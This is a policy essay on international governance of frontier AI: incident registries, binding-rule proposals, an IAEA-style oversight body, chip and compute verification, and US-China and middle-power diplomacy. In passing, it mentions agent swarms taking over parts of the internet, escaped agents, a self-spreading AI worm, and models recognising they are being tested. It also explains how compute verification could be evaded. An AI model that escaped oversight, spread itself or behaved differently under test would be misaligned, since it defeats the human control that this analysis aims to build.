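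Germany might then hear from the AI Office. Its hospital would probably have already reported the attack under EU cybersecurity law, but perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. Canada and Nigeria are among the eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents, so they would depend on hearing from their hospitals, a friendly government or a developer that chose to tell them. Other developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum might get a warning through it.

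Suppose that all these organisations had joined a registry with a scenario for attacks on hospitals. The developer's plan might be to close the accounts, save the logs, and call the other developers and every affected country's cybersecurity agency within an hour. Each agency's plan would state which hospitals it would warn and how. Reviewers might have noticed months earlier that the developer had no contact in Nigeria, and a drill might have shown that nobody answered the Canadian number at night.

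The registry would make it more likely that the developer knew whom to call and that those people knew what to do, but it would not send any of these warnings itself. If the first registries cover only one or two countries, as Mengesha expects, an American one might leave out all three hospitals' governments. A duty to notify affected countries, like the one in the nuclear convention, would fill that gap.

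Neither would help much if the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, because its developer would probably see nothing. The first useful report would have to come from a victim or a security researcher. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, or self-spreading program, that adapted its strategy as it moved between devices. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this result as a reason for independent incident reporting.

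### Objections to sharing

Companies that fear for their trade secrets can issue an emergency warning without revealing many of them, because it needs to cover only what is happening, who is in danger, what to block and whom to call. They can give a full account of the cause later, in confidence. Response plans reveal more, so Mengesha would let outsiders read the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. Governments have their own reason for secrecy, because their spies can also use a weakness in a widely used model.

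Liability is a harder problem because a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, so a company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, or a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting quickly.

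Warnings can also tip off attackers, who may destroy evidence or speed up the attack. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of 20 agencies has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent. This is a good reason to send the first warning only to those who can act on it, and to publish the details after the hospitals have secured their systems. It does little to justify withholding the warning altogether, because the hospitals may not know about the attack.

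## Binding rules, an international oversight body and verification

In most countries a developer can ignore the duties to test, disclose and warn without breaking any law. Since 2025 researchers, company employees, heads of government and developers themselves have proposed making some of these duties enforceable. The proposals differ in what they would require and who would have to comply, and almost none gives a numerical threshold for when a rule would apply.

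### What the proposals would bind

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the oldest of these proposals and the most absolute, since a red line is something nobody may do, whatever safeguards they have. In it, researchers, Nobel laureates and former heads of government urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The text names dangers, such as engineered pandemics and the manipulation of children, but does not list the acts it would forbid. Weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

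On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026). Their request would not bind anyone, but they wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which they thought the world lacked. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

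Twenty-two leaders launched the call for control of frontier models on 21 September, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In the text published there, the best-known demand, mandatory testing before release, is addressed to companies, which should "develop transparent safety protocols" that include such tests. The leaders did not say who would make the tests mandatory. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would act when models crossed capability thresholds, but did not propose any thresholds.

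Seven weeks later, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a further text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In it, developers promise to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment could matter a good deal in countries that have such standards, but it gives companies nothing to comply with where there are none.

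The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four aims: people can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents, outsiders check safety, and safeguards prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to set out standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain would then seek agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be binding, but it concerns cybersecurity. It would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but would not require developers to test their models.

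The most detailed outline of a law comes from the head of a company that it would regulate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for American legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
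2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for risks related to biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later models.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

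The government could also block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. This would go further than the EU's AI Act, under which the AI Office can take a model off the European market but probably cannot stop a company from training one in California. Amodei is not asking for a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If a developer finishes a much better model every 120 days and immediately sets it to work on the next one, it produces about three generations a year. If each model had to wait 60 days and no other work went on in the meantime, the cycle would take 180 days, or two generations a year. A 90-day wait would leave about 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, since staff and older models would keep working.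 Anthropic already makes its models wait 14 days, which on the same assumptions would reduce generations per year only from 3.0 to 2.7.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each limit. Microsoft wants government testing to be a legal condition for releasing the most advanced models, with stricter limits on AI research as it becomes more autonomous. It also suggests that legislatures grant powers before anyone needs them. A regulator could first request information and tests, then attach conditions to a model's use and, as a last resort, restrict a company's access to computing power.

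| Proposal | What it would require | Who would be bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | No crossing of agreed red lines | States and all providers of advanced AI | To be agreed |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Tools for slowing development | Nobody | None |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Testing before release, shared incident reports, perhaps an international body | Companies and states, if they make it law | "Capability thresholds", not defined |
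| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, compliance with national standards | Signatories, politically but not legally | None |
| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Assessment, testing, evaluators, a waiting period, limits on pace | Frontier companies in the United States | "Significantly greater capabilities" for the waiting period |
| Altman and Brockman's memo (November 2026) | Proof of safeguards before each new limit | Frontier developers | Intelligence relative to humans |
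| Microsoft's framework (December 2026) | Government testing, graduated limits, identity checks on buyers of computing power | Developers and computing providers | The most advanced models; frontier-scale computing |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | Human control, reports, independent checks, safeguards | G20 members that agree | None yet |

### What an oversight body could do

The September call names three jobs for a new institution: to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states.

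Setting standards would be the easiest task, since the Network has already agreed on how to run some tests. The new body would also have to decide which results matter. The Network can recommend that testers report how many attempts a model had at a hacking task, but it has no mandate to declare that a success rate of 60 per cent is too dangerous. States would need a voting rule for such decisions, because if every member had to agree, the one with the most to lose could keep every threshold high.

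An international body could verify compliance by sending inspectors into data centres or by auditing national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits the national authorities that inspect airlines, rather than the airlines themselves, and publishes how well each authority performs. A body for AI could work in the same way, leaving each developer's secrets with its own government. Countries would then have to trust one another's regulators, which is difficult when the main company a regulator oversees is a national champion.

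A requirement to convene states would fill a gap, though it sounds weak. If a developer found tomorrow that its model could run a research programme unaided, no rule would oblige anyone to call a meeting, but a treaty could require one within a week. However, the meeting might produce only a statement unless governments had decided beforehand what would follow.

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a single body that sets standards, certifies developers and restricts access to dangerous models. But Constantin reports that all three want the United States to lead it, and that Amodei compares his version to the Federal Aviation Administration, a national regulator. Such a body could start sooner than a UN institution, and its rules would be enforceable in court. Other countries may wonder whose interests it would serve. According to the Council on Foreign Relations'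 *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. An American-led body with power over access could also cut off a foreign hospital or bank.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who propose an international body often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors check the declarations. Verification is helped by the fact that a frontier model, like a bomb, requires a scarce physical input, in this case the most advanced chips. Only a few companies can make them, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

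The comparison with nuclear inspections weakens further when one considers what inspectors would measure. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics, whereas the amount of computation needed to train a dangerous model falls every year. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, while the chips that train a model can also be used to run commercial services. Finished models are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who accounts for every chip may still miss the theft of a model.

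In 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency did not adopt a model agreement giving inspectors wider access until 1997. It cannot punish countries itself, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Any of the council's five permanent members can then veto a response. Those five are also the recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they admit inspectors only voluntarily and never to their weapons. If AI followed that pattern, inspectors would examine the countries that train few frontier models but would need permission to inspect the others.

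The International Atomic Energy Agency is a good model for declarations, routine checks and the confidential handling of what inspectors see, but a poor one for deciding who is subject to these rules.

### How verification would work

Verification would begin with a register in which owners of advanced AI chips declare how many they have and where, and developers declare large training runs before starting them. Many companies rent chips instead of buying them, so the register would also need the customers' names. Microsoft proposes "Know Your Customer" rules, like those for banks, under which computing providers would identify who is buying frontier-scale computing power and who ultimately controls it.

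Next, someone would compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records, customs records and electricity companies' data on what each site consumes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so 29,000 of them draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A site of that size is hard to overlook if officials are looking for it.

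Inspectors would then visit and check a random sample of the declared chips. If 5 per cent were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, inspectors would have to sample about 300 for the same chance, but 1 per cent of the 29,000 declared chips is 290, too few to train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

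Counting chips shows how much a developer could have computed. To find out what it did compute, inspectors would need a record of how the chips' time was used, much like the records nuclear inspectors keep of material. Suppose a site has enough capacity for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and its owner can show that customers used 70 per cent of it. The other 30 per cent would be enough for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors could then ask the owner about that unexplained capacity, which might have an innocent explanation, such as idle machines.

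Visits also have to be frequent enough to catch a run in progress. A cluster of 100,000 chips can finish the same run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, and several companies have clusters of that size. An inspector who came once a month might miss the run by visiting just before it started and just after it ended. Continuous records would work better than visits, provided that the developer could not alter them.

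The fourth step is to test the resulting model. The Network has described methods for doing this and their pitfalls. Inspectors must also make sure that the model they tested is the one in use. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the fingerprints of the two models match, they have the same weights, but safeguards outside the weights, such as filters, may still differ.

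Each step includes protecting secrets. The developer could keep the model on its own computers while inspectors ran agreed tests and took away only the scores. Protecting secrets is harder when a finding makes no sense without them, as METR discovered when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence about the speed of research. One answer is to let a small cleared group see everything and publish only its conclusions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He proposes them for companies in democracies and expects verification to be much harder with authoritarian governments.

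Even a well-designed verification system would be better at confirming declared activity than at ruling out undeclared activity. Many chips were sold before any register existed, and smaller sites are harder to notice. Some kinds of training look much like ordinary use of a model, and inspectors cannot detect an idea for a better training method. Deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so these gaps matter most where the gain from cheating is greatest.

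### What happens to a computing threshold

Many proposals for verification rely on training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The number of chips such a run needs is

chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds).

Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would take about 29,000 chips, assuming each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed. The calculation is 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6).

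Now suppose that training methods become three times as efficient, so that a developer gets the same model from a third of the computation. It then needs about 9,600 chips, and its run of 3.3 × 10^25 operations is below the legal threshold. The model is just as dangerous, but the law no longer covers it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. If that continued, the same model would become cheaper as follows, at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour:

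| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | $5 million |

After three years the run would also be below the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Whether legislators should lower the threshold each year depends on what the rule is for, and a single threshold cannot address both a particular danger and the unknown abilities of the very best models. To address a particular danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, they have to lower the threshold as methods improve. If they are worried about unknown abilities, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow, or it will soon cover models that everyone has already tested and understood.

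Falling thresholds also make verification harder. If inspectors can reliably find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, a limit that corresponds to 29,000 chips is almost three times that size. A year of progress would lower the limit to about the smallest cluster they can reliably find.

### Loss as another measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, since this measure takes better methods into account (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss, and its loss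 is 0.69. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although they help competitors.

METR's analysis of those figures suggests that a fixed limit on pretraining loss could quickly become outdated. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a regulator had set a limit in January at 0.05 below the loss of the best existing model, developers would have taken two years and three months to reach it at the old rate, but less than four months at the new rate, leaving very little time to hire testers.

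A computing threshold would have detected the change if OpenAI simply used many more chips, but could have missed much of it if OpenAI found better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that both contributed. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it previously could not. The jump would then be a one-off, and loss might return to a slower decline. The data cannot settle the matter because they cover only 13 models from one company, tested on text from that company's own code.

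As a basis for rules, loss is better than computation at capturing gains in efficiency. A METR employee considers it "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But loss is worse at capturing gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect it (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals. Such a limit would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or to spend the waiting time looking for better training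 methods.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that models are improving seven times as fast, since two capability indexes show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

The measures would probably work best in sequence. A regulator can use planned computation to identify a coming training run while there is still time to send evaluators. Loss can show during training whether the model is turning out stronger than expected. Test results should determine what the developer may do with the finished model, because tests are the only one of these measures that directly assesses dangerous abilities. An outdated computing threshold would then lead to a missed notification, which is a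 smaller error than letting a dangerous model through. The regulator could reduce the risk of missed notifications by also requiring notice from any developer whose last model did badly on the tests.

### The case for binding rules now

People who support adopting binding rules today must believe that the danger is close, that voluntary commitments will not contain it, that legislators can define what they want to control, and that delay would do more harm than a flawed law.

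There is solid evidence of near misses, but only forecasts of catastrophe. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Andy Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). None of these people can show that a disaster is a year away, and the UK's own institute considers full self-improvement highly uncertain. Still, a small chance of very large harm is enough reason for a legislator to require a test, if the test costs little by comparison.

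The second belief has the best support. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause when it feared being the only company to keep it, and promises do not bind developers that decline to make them. Amodei argues that a single company could endanger the public by defecting, even if most companies behaved perfectly. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that eleven weeks of public agreement among the companies' leaders had produced no new laws.

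Legislators can easily write a duty to report incidents, admit evaluators or submit a model for testing, and the EU and California have already written some of these. A limit on the pace of progress is harder to write because nobody has a reliable measure of progress. In his introduction to *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an essay by the think tank Institute for Progress, Noah Smith writes that the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A rule against such use would have to distinguish a model that speeds up a researcher's work from one that replaces the researcher, and there are many degrees in between.

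The argument about delay depends on how slowly laws come into force. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that safety advocates had so far settled for transparency laws, export controls and data collection because nothing more seemed possible, and that these were no longer enough. If Congress takes several years to act, it has to begin before the evidence is complete. Microsoft's suggestion of granting powers in advance fits this reasoning, because legislators would do the slow part early and leave the choice of measures until they know more.

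### The case against

In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a group of former presidents, Nobel laureates and AI researchers dismissed as misleading three common objections to binding rules: that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than safety. The group did not say why these were misleading, and opponents of binding rules have better arguments than these.

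David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that the rules would protect the companies that asked for them, because assessments, audits and evaluators cost about the same whatever a company's size. A large developer with one family of models, he says, can spread that cost over billions in revenue, but a start-up or a business that maintains many small custom models can't.

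The first steps of Sacks's argument are right, but his conclusion depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose compliance costs $5 million per model. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations spends about $139 million on computing alone, so compliance would add less than 4 per cent. A threshold at that level would not cover the start-ups Sacks has in mind. His argument becomes stronger as methods improve, however, because equally dangerous models can be trained with less computing. If legislators lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, within two years they would be regulating companies whose training runs cost $15 million, for which compliance would add a third, and eventually they would be regulating small companies.

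Exempting small models also carries a risk. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates respond that people can download smaller models and customise them until few safeguards remain. A law could require the original developer to test for this before publishing the weights, without placing any duty on a business that adapts the model for a task such as sorting invoices.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. They may be right, but Amodei is asking for a government that could stop Anthropic from training its own models, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Legislators can guard against the companies' self-interest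 by using their evidence but writing the thresholds without them.

A more serious objection is that a government that can stop a training run for safety can also stop one to punish a critic or favour a friend, and companies would have reason to keep quiet about both. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent officials from making such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic lends this proposal some support, since it shows that the American government already restricts models when it wants to. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would limit that power as well as extend it. How well it limited the power would depend largely on whether courts could review decisions based on secret intelligence.

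Opponents can also say that a law would bind careful companies at home but not their rivals abroad. Amodei would respond by combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better protection of model weights. Some domestic rules are worth having whether or not the main AI powers would accept common ones, because a developer that reports an incident or lets a tester in for two weeks loses very little ground to a competitor.

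The last objection is that a bad rule is hard to repeal. This is a strong argument against a fixed limit on computation or loss, because a limit set in January 2026 would already look wrong. Duties to notify, test and report would still be useful if the threshold were wrong by a factor of three, so the objection to them is much weaker. A legislature could enact those duties now, let an expert agency revise the thresholds every six months, and require a new vote before any cap on the pace of development.

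## Which countries must take part

Even a law with well-chosen thresholds binds only the countries that adopt it, but frontier models could harm people everywhere. Governments that want common rules therefore have to decide which countries to invite, and they disagree about that almost as much as about the rules.

### Three designs

A *universal* agreement is open to every country, usually through the United Nations. A *club* is an agreement among like-minded states, which may admit others later. In a *two-power deal*, the United States and China settle the main terms, and other countries then join.

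| | Universal agreement | Club | Two-power deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | High, since every country has a say | Limited outside the club | Low at first, since two countries write rules for all |
| Speed | Slow | Fairly fast | Fast if both leaders want it; otherwise nothing happens |
| Developers covered | All, but probably by weak duties | Members' own, and foreign ones that sell there | Nearly all the leading ones |
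| Main weakness | A few objectors can dilute the text | Outsiders carry on as before | A quarrel over trade or Taiwan can end it |
| Precedent | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Financial Action Task Force | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Universal agreements tend to be slow or weak because every country must accept them. If each country independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a strict text, two countries would both accept it 90 per cent of the time, and 20 countries would all accept it 36 per cent of the time. For the 193 members of the UN, the chance would be about one in 20,000. Real governments improve these odds by bargaining, but they often do so by weakening the text until the last few countries can accept it.

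The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, can take effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. This rule was meant to bring in every country with nuclear technology, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. Thirty years later, several of them, including the United States and China, still have not ratified the treaty.

A club of countries can influence many non-members if they need something it controls. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, largely because banks are wary of places on its blacklist. Many of those countries had no part in writing the standards, and some resent them.

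The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a deal between two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. They submitted identical drafts in 1967 because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and the treaty let both keep their own weapons. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. An American-Chinese deal on AI might likewise be easier to reach if it limits others, for example by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, than if it limits the two powers themselves.

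The UN Security Council, which discussed AI in September 2026, combines features of all three designs. Its 15 members can bind every country in the UN without ratification. They did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could cover models that help people make such weapons, but the United States and China could each veto it.

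So far, few frontier developers are based in the 21 countries behind September's call for control of frontier models. Those countries do not include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. Of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments, 15 have their headquarters in the United States, China or France, so at most five are based in the 21 countries. The European Commission's support probably matters more than that of any single country, because the Commission can enforce the AI Act against every developer that sells in the EU.

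Not all the absentees oppose the idea. Britain and France have each promoted their own text. Timing may also partly explain Britain's absence, since Andy Burnham was due to meet President Trump for the first time as prime minister the day after the call came out. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham planned to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach, and presented Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China.

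### Where Washington stands

Trump objects more to working with China than to safeguards themselves. On 13 September he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Eleven days later, just before he received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

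After the summit, Trump ruled out joint work with China, saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). On 29 September he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*), and the same day he signed the voluntary accord with six of them. He has since said he does not mind guardrails. But when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

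His administration nevertheless agreed with China at the September summit to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), while the Chinese text still uses "AI".

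The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the two-party game, a leader that slows down loses part of its lead, whereas a government that warns its rival about an escaped model gives up very little and may protect its own hospitals and banks. The governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This is a bigger step because a good test of hacking skill reveals something about how to hack. But they could share general methods, such as how to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, without sharing the dangerous questions.

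The channel's usefulness will depend on details that the governments have not announced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Either side could also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who speak every month are more likely to answer a call in an emergency, so the remedy is regular contact, as the title of an essay by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) suggests, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

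### Where Beijing stands

China asks for a universal framework. At a G20 ministers' meeting in September, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for global governance based on broad consensus and said the UN should be the main channel for setting standards. He also described open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries (Yicai, *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*, 2026).

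China has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, and the organization would probably be based there. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference mentions the proposal in a report, where it also argues for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as the product of a "zero-sum game mindset".

These positions suit China, which is behind in the race and has trouble buying the best chips. Shared technology would help it catch up, and an end to export controls would help even more. A universal forum would also give votes to many developing countries that China courts, and its slow pace would not delay Chinese developers. None of this shows that Beijing is insincere about safety. It cares a great deal about control at home, which gives it its own reasons to fear a model that nobody controls.

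A better test of China's intentions would be whether it accepted a significant constraint, such as letting foreign testers examine its developers' best models before release. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets foreigners test the models, but only after release. The proposed organisation would be stronger evidence of China's commitment if it had the power to arrange testing before release. If it mainly distributed models and training to friendly countries, it could become a second club with its own standards and developers.

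### What the G20 could agree on

The two powers did accept one common text in 2026, a consensus statement that G20 ministers issued on 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. It left each country sovereign over its own rules. The day before, a White House official had said that Washington would press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

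The statement came with the Carolina Principles for new technologies, which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said governments can apply "within any legal system". The principles recommend that governments use each sector's existing rules where they can, and write new ones only for really new problems (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). Escaped agents seem to be a new problem, but they are not among the statement's six themes, which are innovation policy, prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)).

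All 20 members agreed, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "no small feat". The G20 can reach consensus on AI despite the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but it did so by leaving severe risk off its list of themes and asking nobody to give up any authority. For the Manchester Compact, Britain would have to persuade the same members to accept outside checks on their most valuable companies.

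### Access as leverage

A country that hosts frontier developers can reward or punish other countries by deciding who may use the developers' models. The US government demonstrated this in June 2026, when its export-control order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals' use of the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On 12 June all users lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from other users.

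Willemijn Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary responsible for the digital economy, told parliament in written answers on 31 August that the US government had not warned the Dutch government, and that no European model was as good as the two that had become unavailable. By then the restrictions had ended, and she expected little direct damage to Dutch business, because other good models remained available and freely downloadable ones were not far behind. She was more worried that, in the longer term, companies that cannot use the best models might find it harder to find and fix flaws in their software.

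Her answers also show the limits of this kind of leverage. The strength of a threat to withhold a model depends roughly on how much better that model is than the next best one a country can get, so the threat weakens as open-weight models improve. Using the threat weakens it further, because it gives other countries a reason to find alternatives. The Dutch government had already sent parliament a strategy in July for building coalitions with like-minded countries, aimed at reducing Europe's dependence on a few foreign providers.

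Switching to open-weight models has mixed effects on safety. A country that switches can no longer lose access overnight, but the more often the US government uses access to pressure other countries, the more of the world's AI may run beyond any developer's control.

Access could also be a reward. Less than a week after the cut-off, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The nuclear treaty similarly promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb and accept inspections. A scheme for AI could offer reliable access to countries that protect their data centres, report incidents promptly and help with testing. If the conditions were public, India or Kenya could meet them and join. If membership depended on good relations with Washington, the scheme would do little for safety, and members would have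 to worry about losing access in a dispute.

### What middle powers hold

Middle powers, meaning countries with influence but no developer at the very front, have some leverage of their own.

Access to their markets gives countries their most useful leverage over AI developers, provided that they act together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer earns $10 billion a year in profit and that a testing duty would cost it $500 million a year, mostly through delays. If one country that supplies 2 per cent of the profit imposes the duty, leaving costs the developer only $200 million a year, so it leaves. If a group of countries that supplies 20 per cent imposes it, leaving costs $2 billion a year, so the developer complies. Developers do sometimes withhold products from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its new models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

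Market power, like the AI Act, mainly affects what a company sells. Countries that kept out a dangerous model would prevent some misuse by their own residents, but not an attack launched from abroad.

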